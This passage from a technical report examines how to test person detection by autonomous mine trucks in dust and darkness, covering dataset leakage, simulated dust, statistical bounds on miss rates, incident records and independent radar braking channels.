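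Even when each encounter is kept whole, test data can resemble training data too closely, because two encounters in the same plume share its colour, the sun's position and the mud on the lens. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three ways of dividing data for a network that separates surface colour from lighting. The network's quality score was 17.65 decibels with shuffled frames, 17.28 when it trained on the earlier part of each scene and was tested on the later part, and 16.16 on entirely new scenes. Splitting by time therefore removed only about a quarter of the inflation caused by shuffling. Using the same places for training and testing can also inflate scores, because a network can memorise the background instead of learning the object, as *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) describes for drone video. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that scores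 for road-mapping networks dropped significantly once the test places were geographically separate.

The size of the effect varies. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), grouping image patches by scene instead of shuffling them lowered the average score only from 0.913 to 0.903 over 30 runs, and in 10 of those runs it did not lower the score. A developer cannot know beforehand how large the effect will be, so a mine should still hold out whole dust events and whole shifts for testing.

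Whether to test a detector at sites excluded from training depends on where it is claimed to work. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025), a set of recordings from three road intersections, provides one split for testing at known intersections and another for testing at an intersection absent from training. A detector trained and used at one pit needs testing on recordings from that pit made months after the training data, because the roads move as the pit grows. If a manufacturer sells the same detector to other mines, it also needs testing at a mine absent from training. A lower score at a new site may only mean that the site is harder. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) therefore pairs its held-out-site test with an ordinary split confined to the same driving environment, to isolate the effect of the site.

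### What the mining data sets contain

In 2018 the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) began an early attempt to build a shared mining test set. The project page for *A baseline dataset for performance evaluation of visual detection and classification techniques* describes a plan to record a few mines in varied conditions with one set of sensors and label the recordings. The longer-term goal was to recognise people, light vehicles and heavy vehicles at significant distances, night and day, as a haul truck must. The page gives no sample sizes or results.

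Li, Li and colleagues (2022) describe *AutoMine* as the first open-pit data set for autonomous driving. It has 18,000 labelled frames of lidar and camera data from five strip mines in northern China, recorded from an SUV, a wide-body truck and a Komatsu haul truck. The dust and snow are real, but only two scenes, recorded consecutively, are at night. The team picked frames partly by hand, preferring high-quality ones with more objects, so the set probably under-represents thick dust and the empty roads where false alarms occur.

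The detectors did worst on people. The best lidar network scored 81% average precision on trucks and 62% on civilian vehicles. On pedestrians it scored 50% when trained on pedestrians alone, but 37% when trained on trucks and pedestrians together, while its truck score stayed at 81%. Li and colleagues attribute the low pedestrian scores to the small number of pedestrian examples and the few lidar points that land on each person.

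Even these figures overstate how well the detectors would work for a truck. The scoring gives extra weight to near objects, on the grounds that remote ones are "neither important nor easy to detect". But a truck that needs 68 metres to stop at 40 km/h must detect objects in the farthest of the five distance bands, which starts at 60 metres, and the results include no separate score for that band.

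Later datasets mainly add sites and sensors rather than recordings of people in dust. *AutoMine* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2025) extended the recordings to eight mines and five vehicles, but used them to compare navigation methods. Gui's *Dataset of 4D mmWave radar point clouds in the open pit mine* provides radar, lidar and camera data from loading sites, dumps and connecting roads. Its description lists dark and overcast conditions but no dust.

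Two underground datasets contain people. *DIS-Mine* (2024) introduced ImageMine, a set of surveillance video recorded in extremely low light at an experimental mine in Missouri. Roughly 80 to 100 images come from the opening frames of each video, so shuffling them before splitting will cause leakage between training and test sets. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Underground Miner Detection in Diverse Scenario* (2025) offers thermal images of miners at work, with baseline tests of four detector families. Both datasets serve rescue work. A fixed camera or a rescue robot has a different viewpoint from a loader, and a rescue team can check a detection a second time.

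The shortage of data has practical causes. Ranasinghe, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *From 3D Perception to Safety Reasoning*, point out that working coal panels are hard to get into, hazardous scenes are hard to record safely, and explosion-protection rules restrict research equipment. Anti, Frimpong and Raza (2026), in *Vehicle Autonomy to Ecosystem Intelligence*, reviewed 100 studies and concluded that the main bottleneck for camera detection in surface mines is the lack of large public labelled data sets, not network design. That is plausible for haze and unfamiliar machines, but more labels would not help in dust so thick that almost no light from a person reaches the camera.

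### Scores on dusty and dark mining images

*MBFILNet* (2025) reports the most detailed recent result for dust, using a modified YOLOv8 for driverless trucks in open pits. Its dataset, Dusty Open-pit Mine, has 7,371 images of bulldozers, trucks, excavators and loaders, but no class for people. To avoid leakage, the team kept adjacent frames together and took the training and test images from different periods.

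The modified network reached 72.0% mAP, against 70.0% for the standard YOLOv8. Five training runs varied by only about 0.2 points, so the gain is repeatable on this test set. In heavy dust, with visibility below 30 metres, the score was 68.7%, based on about 160 images, or 11% of the test set.

A loss of three points in such dust is surprisingly small. At 30 metres' visibility, about 0.1% of the light from an object 68 metres away reaches a camera. The labelled machines were therefore probably close, or in front of the worst of the dust, or the annotators labelled only the machines they could see. Some of the test images may also have contained artificial dust. The dataset mixes real dusty images with images generated by a neural network, and the paper does not make clear how many generated images are in the test set.

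Scores from dark mines are less specific. Anti and colleagues report that a heavily modified YOLOv5 reached 71.9% mAP using Mine ExDark, a set of specialised low-visibility images. This was 4.4 points above the unmodified network, but they do not give the light level or dust density for the result. *Enhancing Autonomous Truck Navigation in Underground Mines* (Essien and Frimpong, 2025) cites an accuracy of 91.4% for a modified YOLOv8 using ordinary cameras in underground coal mines. It also describes a system that finds pedestrians with thermal and depth cameras, which mist and motion could disturb.

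Ranasinghe and colleagues report 92.7% overall accuracy for a network that labels each small block of a three-dimensional underground scan as an object such as a person, machine part or roof support. Their data combine real tunnel scans, deliberately placed objects and a simulated coal face. Overall accuracy is a weak measure of safety here, because if people fill 1% of the blocks, a network that never recognises a person can still score 99%.

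None of these figures is for a moving mine vehicle detecting people in real, measured dust. The University of Waterloo's trailer trial comes closer because its dust was real, and YOLOv8 missed most of the people in that trial.

### Adding dust to clear recordings

An advantage of artificial dust over real dust is that the labels come from the clear recording, so the tester knows exactly where a person is even when the dust hides them.

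The usual formula for images mixes each pixel's original brightness J with the glow of the dust A:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−σd)

Here t is the transmittance over the distance d to the object. For example, a person might have a brightness of 40 and the road behind them 120, on a scale of 0 to 255, in dust of brightness 180. At 50 metres in 100-metre visibility, t is 0.22, so the person appears at 149 and the road at 167. The dust has reduced the difference between them from 80 levels to 18.

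The formula requires a distance for every pixel, which a lidar or stereo camera can supply. With a single σ, it produces an even haze. A test will be too easy unless it models a plume with a three-dimensional map of density and, for a night scene, also includes the glare of the truck's own lamps and the extra noise of a dim image.

Alternatively, a network can learn what dust looks like. *MBFILNet* used CycleGAN, which trains on a set of clean images and a set of dusty ones, without needing clean and dusty versions of the same scene. One network turns clean images into dusty ones, another does the reverse, and two more classify images as real or generated. The first two are trained to produce images that the classifiers accept as real, and to recover the original image when it is converted and then converted back.

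The results can look convincing, with uneven clouds and the right tint, but nothing in this training measures how much light gets through, so the paper's description of the dust as physically accurate goes too far. The round trip also rewards the first network for leaving traces of whatever the dust covered, because the second network needs them to restore the original. A detector may learn to use these traces, which real dust does not leave.

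For lidar, the software takes a recording made in clear air and multiplies each point's echo by exp(−2σR) to account for the trip out and back over range R. It deletes the point if the result is below the receiver's threshold, and adds false points where the dust itself would return a strong enough echo. At 50 metres in 100-metre visibility, 5% of the signal remains. This removes dark overalls that returned ten times the threshold in clear air, but keeps a reflective strip that returned a hundred times the threshold.

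### Simulated weather and dust storms

A full simulator generates the scene as well as the dust, so testers can change one condition and keep the rest constant. To allow this, Bunzel, Geibler and Klause (2024) built a simulation in the Unity game engine for *Measuring the Effects of Environmental Influences on Object Detection*. Ordinary benchmarks lack labels for weather intensity, which makes it hard to find the intensity at which a detector starts to fail.

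In *Analysis of Automotive Lidar Corner Cases Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Alavi, Illing and colleagues (2025) simulated dust storms, rain, fog, snow and polluted air. Carla, a driving simulator, produced the road scene and a perfect set of lidar points. A sensor model then weakened each echo to account for distance, surface and weather, added backscatter, and discarded everything below a threshold. The targets were a white car that reflected 80% of the light and a black car that reflected 4%.

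The black car returned no points once fog cut visibility below 140 metres, with both cars 23 metres away. In dust, points disappeared at better visibility than in fog. Alavi and colleagues had expected this because they assumed in their formulas that silica dust scatters less light forward than water does, and so weakens the beam more at the same visibility.

A second experiment used a different lidar, the 64-laser Velodyne HDL-64E, and fed its simulated points to a published learned detector. The black car was detectable at about 60 metres at most in any weather, compared with a theoretical 240 metres for the white car. Inverse-square loss explains most of the gap, since a surface that reflects 20 times as much light should be detectable about 4.5 times as far away. A truck that needs a detection range of 68 metres would not detect an object that dark at the required distance, even on a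 clear day.

The detector also failed to recognise the white car at some long distances, even though the sensor data still contained points from it. The team suspects that the pattern of those points caused the failures. But the network was trained on real recordings, so the cause may equally be something unrealistic in the simulated ones, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

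Existing mining simulators mostly test things other than object detection. BUAA Trans Mine Group's *MineSim* tests how trucks plan their routes in open pits, so its results are not evidence about detection. *SimMining-3D* (2023) is more relevant because it provides synthetic lidar scenes of pit benches, with sensors at several heights, for training detectors that will later be used on real scans. These scenes could make up for the lack of recordings from tall trucks, but a detector trained on them must still be tested on real scans.

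### Checking a simulator against measurements

AMLAS treats every simulator as a simplification and calls for the developer to identify its gaps and show that they do not materially affect safety. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) requires the simulator to be accurate, meaning that it replicates real-world dynamics, and complete, meaning that it covers the operating environment.

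Alavi and colleagues did part of this by tuning their lidar model to published sensor data and using a pipeline that earlier work had compared with physical experiments. They modelled their tests on experiments with a white car in a weather chamber, which covered only rain and fog. They had no physical counterpart for snow, dust or polluted air, so the dust results are extrapolated from formulas. The data needed to calculate an error margin for the physical experiments were not public. The simulated dust is also uniform, unlike the plume behind a truck, because a single visibility value describes each storm.

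A mine could close much of this gap in four steps:

1. Record a dummy in real dust with instruments logging the transmittance, and rebuild the same scene in the simulator.
2. Compare the raw data, including the number of points on the dummy, their brightness and the false points from the cloud.
3. Run the same frozen detector on both versions and compare the results encounter by encounter.
4. Repeat the comparison at a place and dust density that nobody used to tune the simulator.

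The third step must compare each real encounter with its simulated copy, because totals can agree by luck. Suppose the detector misses the dummy in 20 of 100 real encounters and in 20 of the 100 simulated copies. If only four encounters are misses in both sets, the simulator predicted which encounters would be missed no better than chance, since two unrelated sets of 20 would overlap by four on average.

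The Nivelstein project plans a comparison of this kind. Until such a comparison succeeds, a pass in simulated dust cannot support a claimed miss rate. A failure in simulated dust is more useful, because engineers can recreate the scene with a dummy and check whether the detector fails there too.

### Does cleaning up the image help?

Some systems try to remove the dust from an image, or brighten a dark one, before the detector processes it. Dehazing can run the dust formula backwards:

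J = (I − A)/t + A

The difficulty comes from dividing by t. When t is 0.05, as it is for a person 50 metres away in 50-metre visibility, the 80-level difference between person and road shrinks to 4. Dividing by 0.05 restores the difference to 80, but adjacent levels are then 20 apart, and random noise of 2 levels becomes 40.

Learned enhancers hide this noise by producing a plausible clean picture. If nearly all the roads in its training images were empty, an enhancer may replace a faintly visible person with road. It can also turn a swirl of dust into a human shape. These errors barely change image-quality scores because they can affect so few pixels. In the camera images that Li and colleagues published in 2022, a pedestrian 68 metres away would cover about 600 of 3.1 million pixels.

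There are still good reasons to try it. Most detectors learned from clear images, and an enhancer makes dusty ones look more familiar without new labels. The comparison in *MBFILNet* gives a mixed verdict:

| Detector | Restores the image? | mAP on the dusty set |
|---|---|---|
| DSNet | Yes | 68.2% |
| IA-YOLO | Yes | 69.3% |
| YOLOv8 | No | 70.0% |
| BAD-Net | Yes | 71.4% |
| MBFILNet | No | 72.0% |

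Two of the three systems that restore images did worse than plain YOLOv8, and one did better. This comparison shows that restoration does not automatically improve detection, but it is not conclusive about the effect of restoration, because the systems also differ in other ways and the team was promoting a method that does not use it. The team also noticed that BAD-Net, the best of the three, removed some useful detail of the objects along with the dust.

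Enhancement is easier to justify in the dark, where Rahman and colleagues noted that standard segmentation networks fail without it. A camera often records finer steps of brightness than it keeps in the output image, so brightening the image before those steps are lost can preserve detail. But a fair trial would also retrain the network without enhancement on the same dark images, since a network can learn to do much of the brightening itself.

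A mine considering an enhancer should run the detector with and without it on the same held-out encounters, with thresholds set to give the same false-alarm rate. The enhancer might cut misses from 30 to 22 in 200 encounters. If the detector found the person in the original image in 6 of those 22, the enhancer caused those misses, and engineers need to know what the six have in common before installing the enhancer on a truck.

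## How much testing or driving would show that misses are rare enough?

Testing two versions of a detector on 200 recorded encounters may show which is better, but it cannot show that either misses as few as 1 person in 1,000. That takes thousands of encounters, and more if many of them happen in the same dust cloud.

### No misses in 3,000 encounters

If a detector misses a fraction p of the people it encounters, and the encounters are independent, its chance of detecting everyone in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 has an 82% chance of completing 200 encounters without a miss, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence that the miss rate is any lower. It has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a miss.

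A test of 3,000 encounters without a miss therefore shows with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000. This means that a detector worse than that limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time. In general, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after n encounters without a miss is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Each miss during the test raises the number of encounters needed. The right-hand column uses the target of 1 in 60,000 from the example mine with 50 trucks.

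| Misses in the test | Encounters to show at most 1 in 1,000 | Encounters to show at most 1 in 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 180,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 285,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 378,000 |
| 3 | 7,750 | 465,000 |

If a truck can drive past a dummy every five minutes, 3,000 runs would take 250 hours, and 180,000 would take about 20 months of testing day and night.

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 3,000 encounters but extend the test to 4,740 whenever they record one miss, a detector exactly on the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If a builder submits ten retrained versions of a detector, each exactly on the limit, the chance that at least one passes rises to 40%.

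A good detector can also fail the test. One that misses 1 person in 10,000 is ten times better than required, but it has a 26% chance of missing somebody in 3,000 encounters and so failing. A test of 4,740 encounters that allows one miss reduces the chance of failure to 8%.

Formulas for other purposes can give very different sample sizes. In the example of the taxiing aircraft, Pai wants the measured miss rate per image to be within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. The formula is

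n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

where ε is the permitted error and δ the chance of exceeding it, and the result is 26,393 independent images. This formula makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, which makes it pessimistic, and the number grows with the square of the precision. Measuring to within 0.1 points would take 3.8 million images. For rare misses, the calculation behind the table is much more economical.

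### Twenty encounters in one dust cloud

Encounters in the same cloud are alike, so if the detector misses the first person, it is more likely to miss the second. Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the encounters are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m encounters per cloud, the number needed grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

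If each cloud has 20 encounters with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect is 6.7, so a test with no misses needs about 20,000 encounters instead of 3,000.

| Encounters per cloud | Design effect | Encounters needed | Clouds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 6,600 | 1,320 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 20,100 | 1,005 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 92,100 | 921 |

Going from 20 to 100 encounters per cloud adds 72,000 encounters and reduces the number of clouds needed by only 84. Testers should spend their time raising new clouds, on different days and roads. They should also use several trucks, because a lidar mounted two degrees too high on one truck affects all of that truck's encounters.

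Estimating ρ is difficult because a test without misses contains no information about whether misses cluster. Testers could compare the distances at which the truck confirmed each dummy. If those distances are similar within a cloud but differ between clouds, the encounters are strongly correlated. The most cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count each cloud as a single trial, much as Patel and Jung did with whole recordings. With a lower ρ, the design effect is still cautious when there are no misses, because many patterns of clustering with the same correlation would need fewer encounters than it implies.

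### A separate bound for each kind of dust and light

Suppose 2,970 of the 3,000 clean encounters were in clear air and 30 were in thick dust at night. The upper bound on the miss rate is 1 in 1,000 overall, but 9.5% for thick dust at night, so the test can't rule out that the detector misses nearly one person in ten in those conditions.

If thick dust at night accounts for 5% of encounters at the mine instead of 1%, the average miss rate could be about 1 in 210.

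Each condition therefore needs its own test. Four bands of visibility and four kinds of lighting make 16 combinations, which need 48,000 independent encounters at 3,000 each. Even then, a detector whose miss rate was exactly at the limit in all 16 would have a 56% chance of passing at least one test. Keeping that chance to 5% takes about 5,800 encounters per combination, or 92,000 in total.

A mine can reduce the work by testing the hardest combinations of conditions fully and only sampling the rest. This is reasonable for the signal, because thinner dust always lets more light through. It is less safe for a learned detector, which may cope with an even grey haze but fail in thin dust lit by oncoming headlights. The mine can also narrow the operational design domain. If the trucks stop whenever visibility falls below 30 metres, the mine doesn't have to show that they detect people in worse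 visibility, but it does need evidence that they stop.

The example mine has 600 encounters with people a year, about 30 of them in dust. At that rate, 3,000 encounters in dust would take about 100 years to occur naturally, so the testers have to stage them.

### What earlier evidence can add

A builder usually has some evidence about the detector before a mine test starts, such as chamber tests, recordings from other pits, or results from a previous version. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with new results. The assessor expresses the existing evidence as a probability distribution over the possible miss rates, called the prior, and updates it with each new encounter.

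The weak point is the prior, because nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible miss rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement from the assessor, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

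If there are no misses in n encounters, the answer has a simple form. Let b be the miss rate the mine can tolerate, ε a stricter goal that the developers aimed for, and θ the assessor's prior confidence that they achieved it. The confidence after the test that the miss rate is at most b is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The table uses a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 and a goal of 1 in 10,000. In the least favourable case, a good detector only just meets the goal and a bad one is only just over the limit, which is when a test is least likely to expose it.

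| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean encounters for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4,810 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | None |

Prior confidence in a system's safety can reduce the amount of driving needed. In a road-vehicle example in Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, it cuts the distance that must be driven without a fatality from 275 million miles to 69 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that fairly high prior confidence could make the amount of testing feasible, but adds that all the testing must use the same version of the software.

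The last row of the table, however, shows that an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no test at all, so whoever chooses the prior can decide the result. The prior should come from evidence that the new test does not reuse, and somebody other than the builder should set it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends using formal methods to elicit the prior from experts, then repeating the calculation with other defensible values. If changing the prior confidence from 90% to 50% reverses the conclusion, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior.

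#### What a single miss costs

Under the conservative method, one miss can undo much of the benefit. A sceptic can argue that a good detector would almost never miss, so the miss proves this one is bad. The assessor can answer only by showing that even good detectors miss some people. If evidence shows that no detector of this kind misses fewer than 1 person in 100,000, then at 80% prior confidence a single miss raises the requirement from 1,730 encounters to about 6,200. Without such a lower limit on the miss rate, no amount of further testing restores the lost confidence.

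Salako and Muhammad found a related problem with operators' logs. They analysed a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not or by failing to intervene when it should. Some logs record only that the monitor failed, not how. In one of their cases, the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of failure it was, and has a lower bound for each kind, needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. With only a count of failures, the same method gives roughly a thousandth of that number, which is dangerously optimistic even though the method is designed to be cautious.

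The bound covers misses and false alarms together, but a mine would want one for misses alone. A truck's log should therefore state whether each detection error was a miss or a false alarm.

#### When a clean run stops helping

All these calculations assume that encounters are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt that assumption, with some odd results. If the assessor starts with too little confidence, testing is futile, because a long enough run of successes lowers confidence in the system. A run with a few failures can also be better evidence of reliability than a run with none.

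A very long run without misses may mean that the detector is good, or that conditions stayed easy throughout. Easy conditions could well explain ten thousand clean encounters in a damp winter. A few scattered misses would at least have been evidence that misses do not come in long clusters. Testers can make easy conditions a less likely explanation by deliberately varying the dust and light, and by logging visibility so that an assessor can check that they did.

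### A new pit, a dry season, a different ore

Critics of statistical testing object that a sample describes only the conditions it came from. A mine might test its detector in pale sandstone dust, then open a pit where the dust is black. The bound on the miss rate from the first pit doesn't apply in the new one, and collecting more data from the first pit would not change that.

One reply is to accept the objection and limit the claim. Salako and Muhammad limit their own results this way, saying assessors should apply them only between significant changes to the software or the surroundings. This is honest, but it leaves the mine with no evidence on its first day in the new pit.

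Staged introduction deals with that first day. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which the operator starts with little exposure and increases it as the clean record grows. On a road, the early exposure involves the public, but a mine can keep people out and use dummies before it relaxes the separation between people and vehicles.

A third reply is to reuse the evidence from the earlier environment. Salako and Zhao cite extensions of the conservative method for a system that moves to a new environment, where the assessor states how confident they are that it performs no worse than before. That confidence needs a physical reason, such as similar particle sizes, ground brightness and transmittance, though the environments may also differ in ways that nobody thought to measure.

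A mine can also estimate how often it will encounter types of dust event that are not in its log. If engineers sort 1,000 dust events into types, and 30 events belong to types that occurred only once, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 3% of future events will be of a type not in the log. The estimate assumes that future events come from the same source as the logged ones, so it can show that a season's sample is too small but cannot predict conditions in a new pit.

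The objection therefore rules out testing a detector once and trusting it everywhere. It is much weaker against a bound on the miss rate if the mine states the conditions where the bound applies and renews it when the pit, season or ore changes.

### What the incident records contain

Driverless trucks have worked in mines since 2008, which is far longer than any test. The broadest public review of their safety is Haight and Burgess-Limerick's *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (2023), funded by NIOSH. The researchers visited ten mines in four countries and looked for incident data worldwide, but found detailed descriptions only in Australia. A search of 91,957 US incidents from 2010 to 2020 found none that involved automated mining equipment.

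The regulator's database in Western Australia had 61 relevant incidents between January 2010 and May 2021, 53 involving haul trucks and eight involving drill rigs. The largest group was 18 incidents in which a staffed vehicle entered the path of a driverless truck, seven of which ended in a collision. Another ten incidents were slides on wet roads. None of the summaries that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote mentions dust, but this is only weak evidence that dust is harmless, because the summaries are a few sentences long and often don't include a cause.

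#### Detected too late

In August 2014, a driverless truck turned across the path of a staffed water cart at the Jimblebar iron ore mine. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the truck was travelling at about 40 km/h at night, and the cart's driver suffered minor injuries. The truck detected the cart but could not stop in time. The control system contained an intersection that nobody had marked on the ground, so the driver did not expect the turn. The regulator lists neither dust nor darkness as a cause. Its report doesn't give the distance at which the truck detected the cart, so outsiders can't judge whether a better detector would have prevented the collision.

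A similar collision in March 2016 comes closer to showing a limit of perception. A water cart drove onto an active ramp, and the truck's view was impaired because the truck was approaching from the cart's offside. The truck braked when the cart came into view, but its wheels locked and it hit the cart.

Light contributed to a near miss in June 2019 by affecting a human driver, not the driverless truck. A lighting tower shone into the windscreen of a water cart at night, and the cart's driver misread the truck's position on the in-cab map. The cart stopped three metres from the truck.

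#### Not detected, or no detection at all

In October 2018, a driverless drill rig hit a parked pickup or similar light vehicle. The mine stopped its other autonomous machines while it tested their hazard detection, which suggests it suspected a miss, but the database does not give the cause. Haight and Burgess-Limerick's interviewees also said that trucks' object detection is not effective in reverse, and that trucks have backed into obstacles the system had not identified.

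In February 2019, a truck at the Christmas Creek mine reversed into a parked truck. According to a press account, the moving truck lost its radio link and stopped, detected the parked truck by lidar when the link returned, and then reversed into it anyway. By that account, whatever went wrong happened after the detection. The company's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed.

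The clearest failure to detect people on foot happened in December 2019. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* says that two trucks stopped, as designed, when a communications trailer failed, and two operators went to recover them by hand. When somebody deactivated the light vehicles nearby, the safety zones around those vehicles disappeared from the control system, and both trucks drove forward as the operators were trying to board. The regulator lists the trucks' failure to detect a person about to board as a contributing cause, but does not list dust or light. The operators were right beside the trucks, where sensors aimed at the road ahead are of little use.

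In May 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales reversed into an excavator in the early afternoon and kept pushing for about 14 seconds. The supervisor was watching a different bulldozer. Mining Monthly reported that the excavator's driver was trapped but rescued unhurt. No collision avoidance system was operating, so the accident shows what can happen without detection but doesn't show how well a detector works.

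Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe how dust built up on the loaders' cameras and scanners at Northparkes, an underground mine in Australia, until the automation failed. While the designers were considering on-board cleaning, the crews worked out a way to dump water on the sensors.

#### Slides and unexplained stops

Many of the newer reports are about grip. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) lists an empty driverless truck that was going down a ramp at 8 km/h when it slid about 100 metres and hit a waiting truck. The summary from three weeks earlier lists a truck that made an emergency stop at 54 km/h and left its lane. One from early 2026 lists two loaded trucks that slid in the same week, one of them into the oncoming lane. The summary for late June 2026 lists two empty trucks that spun 180 degrees, one of them after sliding beside a grader.

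These entries do not mention dust, darkness or a missed object, but they matter for detection because a truck that detects a person at the required distance will still hit them if the road is too slippery for it to stop in time. They also show why false alarms are dangerous. The Canadian summary doesn't explain the emergency stop at 54 km/h, but at Jimblebar suddenly detected objects made several trucks slide out of their lanes, and the trucks could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a vehicle that has no transmitter.

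Some incidents are impossible to classify. Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues report in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* that a driverless truck was involved in an incident with a mechanical shovel at Escondida, a Chilean copper mine, in 2025. The owner, BHP, said that nobody was exposed and that it was still investigating. After an incident at Goonyella in Queensland, a spokesman for the Western Australian regulator told Mining Monthly there was not enough information to draw any conclusion.

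### Fewer accidents, but how many encounters?

Companies' own comparisons favour driverless trucks. At Jimblebar, truck incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million hours between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, while the mine was introducing driverless trucks. Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its staffed ones. For a truck that works 6,000 hours a year, that is about one near miss every 600 years at the autonomous sites and one every 60 years at the staffed ones.

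Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that the overall collision risk appears to be about ten times lower with autonomous trucks than with staffed ones. They caution that most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia and may differ from the others in more than automation. Reporting may differ too, because a driver notices near misses that a driverless truck does not detect. Even so, a tenfold difference is good evidence that the autonomous sites, as currently run, have fewer collisions.

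A fleet's safety record is poor evidence about the detector, because radio positions, traffic rules and closed gates can also prevent collisions. Caterpillar's autonomous trucks, for example, have hauled 8.6 billion tonnes without a reported injury. At 360 tonnes a load, this is about 24 million trips, so by the rule of three the chance of an injury is at most about 1 in 8 million per trip, with 95% confidence. That bound applies to the whole system and doesn't show how often the detector misses.

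An assessor can't turn this record into a miss rate without knowing how often a person was in a truck's path, and nobody has published that number. Suppose it happened once in 100,000 trips, or 240 times in all, and that something else would have prevented an injury after nine misses out of ten. The assessor could then conclude only that the detector misses at most about one person in eight. If the mines kept people out so well that it happened once in a million trips, there were 24 encounters. Under the same nine-in-ten assumption, a detector that missed all 24 people would still have had an 8% chance of a record with no injuries.

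The better a mine keeps people away from its trucks, the less its injury record shows about detection. A mine that cites years without an injury as a reason to let people walk near the trucks is relying on evidence from a period when people were not allowed near them. The record also spans many versions of the software, whereas *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires all the evidence to come from a single version.

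People reach the trucks despite the rules. The Government of British Columbia recorded that a worker there climbed onto a driverless truck in December 2025 to lubricate it without the required protection.

Fleets could collect far better evidence if they logged encounters as carefully as they log the tonnes they haul. Staffed vehicles in the autonomous zone broadcast their positions, so software could check whether a truck's own sensors also detected each one, at what distance and in how much dust. Ordinary driving would then give a miss rate for vehicles. For people on foot, the truck's later data can expose some of its earlier misses. Someone the truck first detects at 40 metres was probably already there when it was 68 metres away, unless they had just stepped onto the road. Salako and Muhammad describe using later data in this way to label a monitor's decisions. If the truck braked, analysts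 have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, which is less certain. To count people the truck never detects, the mine would need a separate record of where they were, for example from tags they carry.

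## Which other safeguards can make up for a detector's weaknesses?

A truck whose detector misses too many people can still be acceptably safe if something else slows or stops it in time, or keeps people out of its way. Such a safeguard only helps if it works when the detector fails, which in a mine is often when there is dust.

### A second channel to the brakes

One option is a second sensor with its own processing and connection to the brakes. A radar could feed a small controller that brakes whenever it receives an echo above a set strength from the road within stopping distance. The controller doesn't have to distinguish a person from a rock. Engineers can assess its hardware and code under ISO 13849, and they can retrain the detector without changing the radar channel.

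If the detector and the radar each miss 1% of people and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person in 1 encounter in 10,000. But some misses have a common cause. Reliability engineers call the share of such misses β, and with a miss probability p for each channel,

probability that both miss = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
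| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |

Dust can be a major common cause of failure in two channels even when nothing connects them. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in dust, and a lidar detector and a camera detector each miss 0.1% of people in clear air and 18.1% in dust. Each misses 1% on average. Even if their misses are unrelated within each condition, both miss the same person in about 1 encounter in 610, nearly always in dust. If the camera is replaced by a radar that misses 1% in both clear air and dust, both detectors miss the same person in about 1 encounter in 10,000 overall, but in about 1 in 550 of the encounters in dust.

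The website Mixed Fleet Underground Autonomy calls this use of dissimilar technologies "diversity" and distinguishes it from "redundancy", in which one component can take over from another. A second lidar provides redundancy if the first breaks, but very little protection against dust.

A lidar and a radar can still fail together. A berm can hide a person from both, and mud can cover both if they sit side by side on the bumper. If both use the same position estimate to locate the road, an error of a few metres can put a person outside the area that either one checks. The Waterloo radar relied on a lidar to measure its own movement, so it would not have been an independent channel on a moving loader.

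Testers can measure how often the radar misses a person whom the learned detector also misses, without staging tens of thousands of encounters. They can create dust in which the detector is known to fail, then count how often the radar also misses a test dummy. If the radar detects the dummy in all of 300 independent encounters in which the detector missed it, then, with 95% confidence, the radar misses at most 1% of the people the detector misses. The result applies only to the causes of failure that the testers staged.

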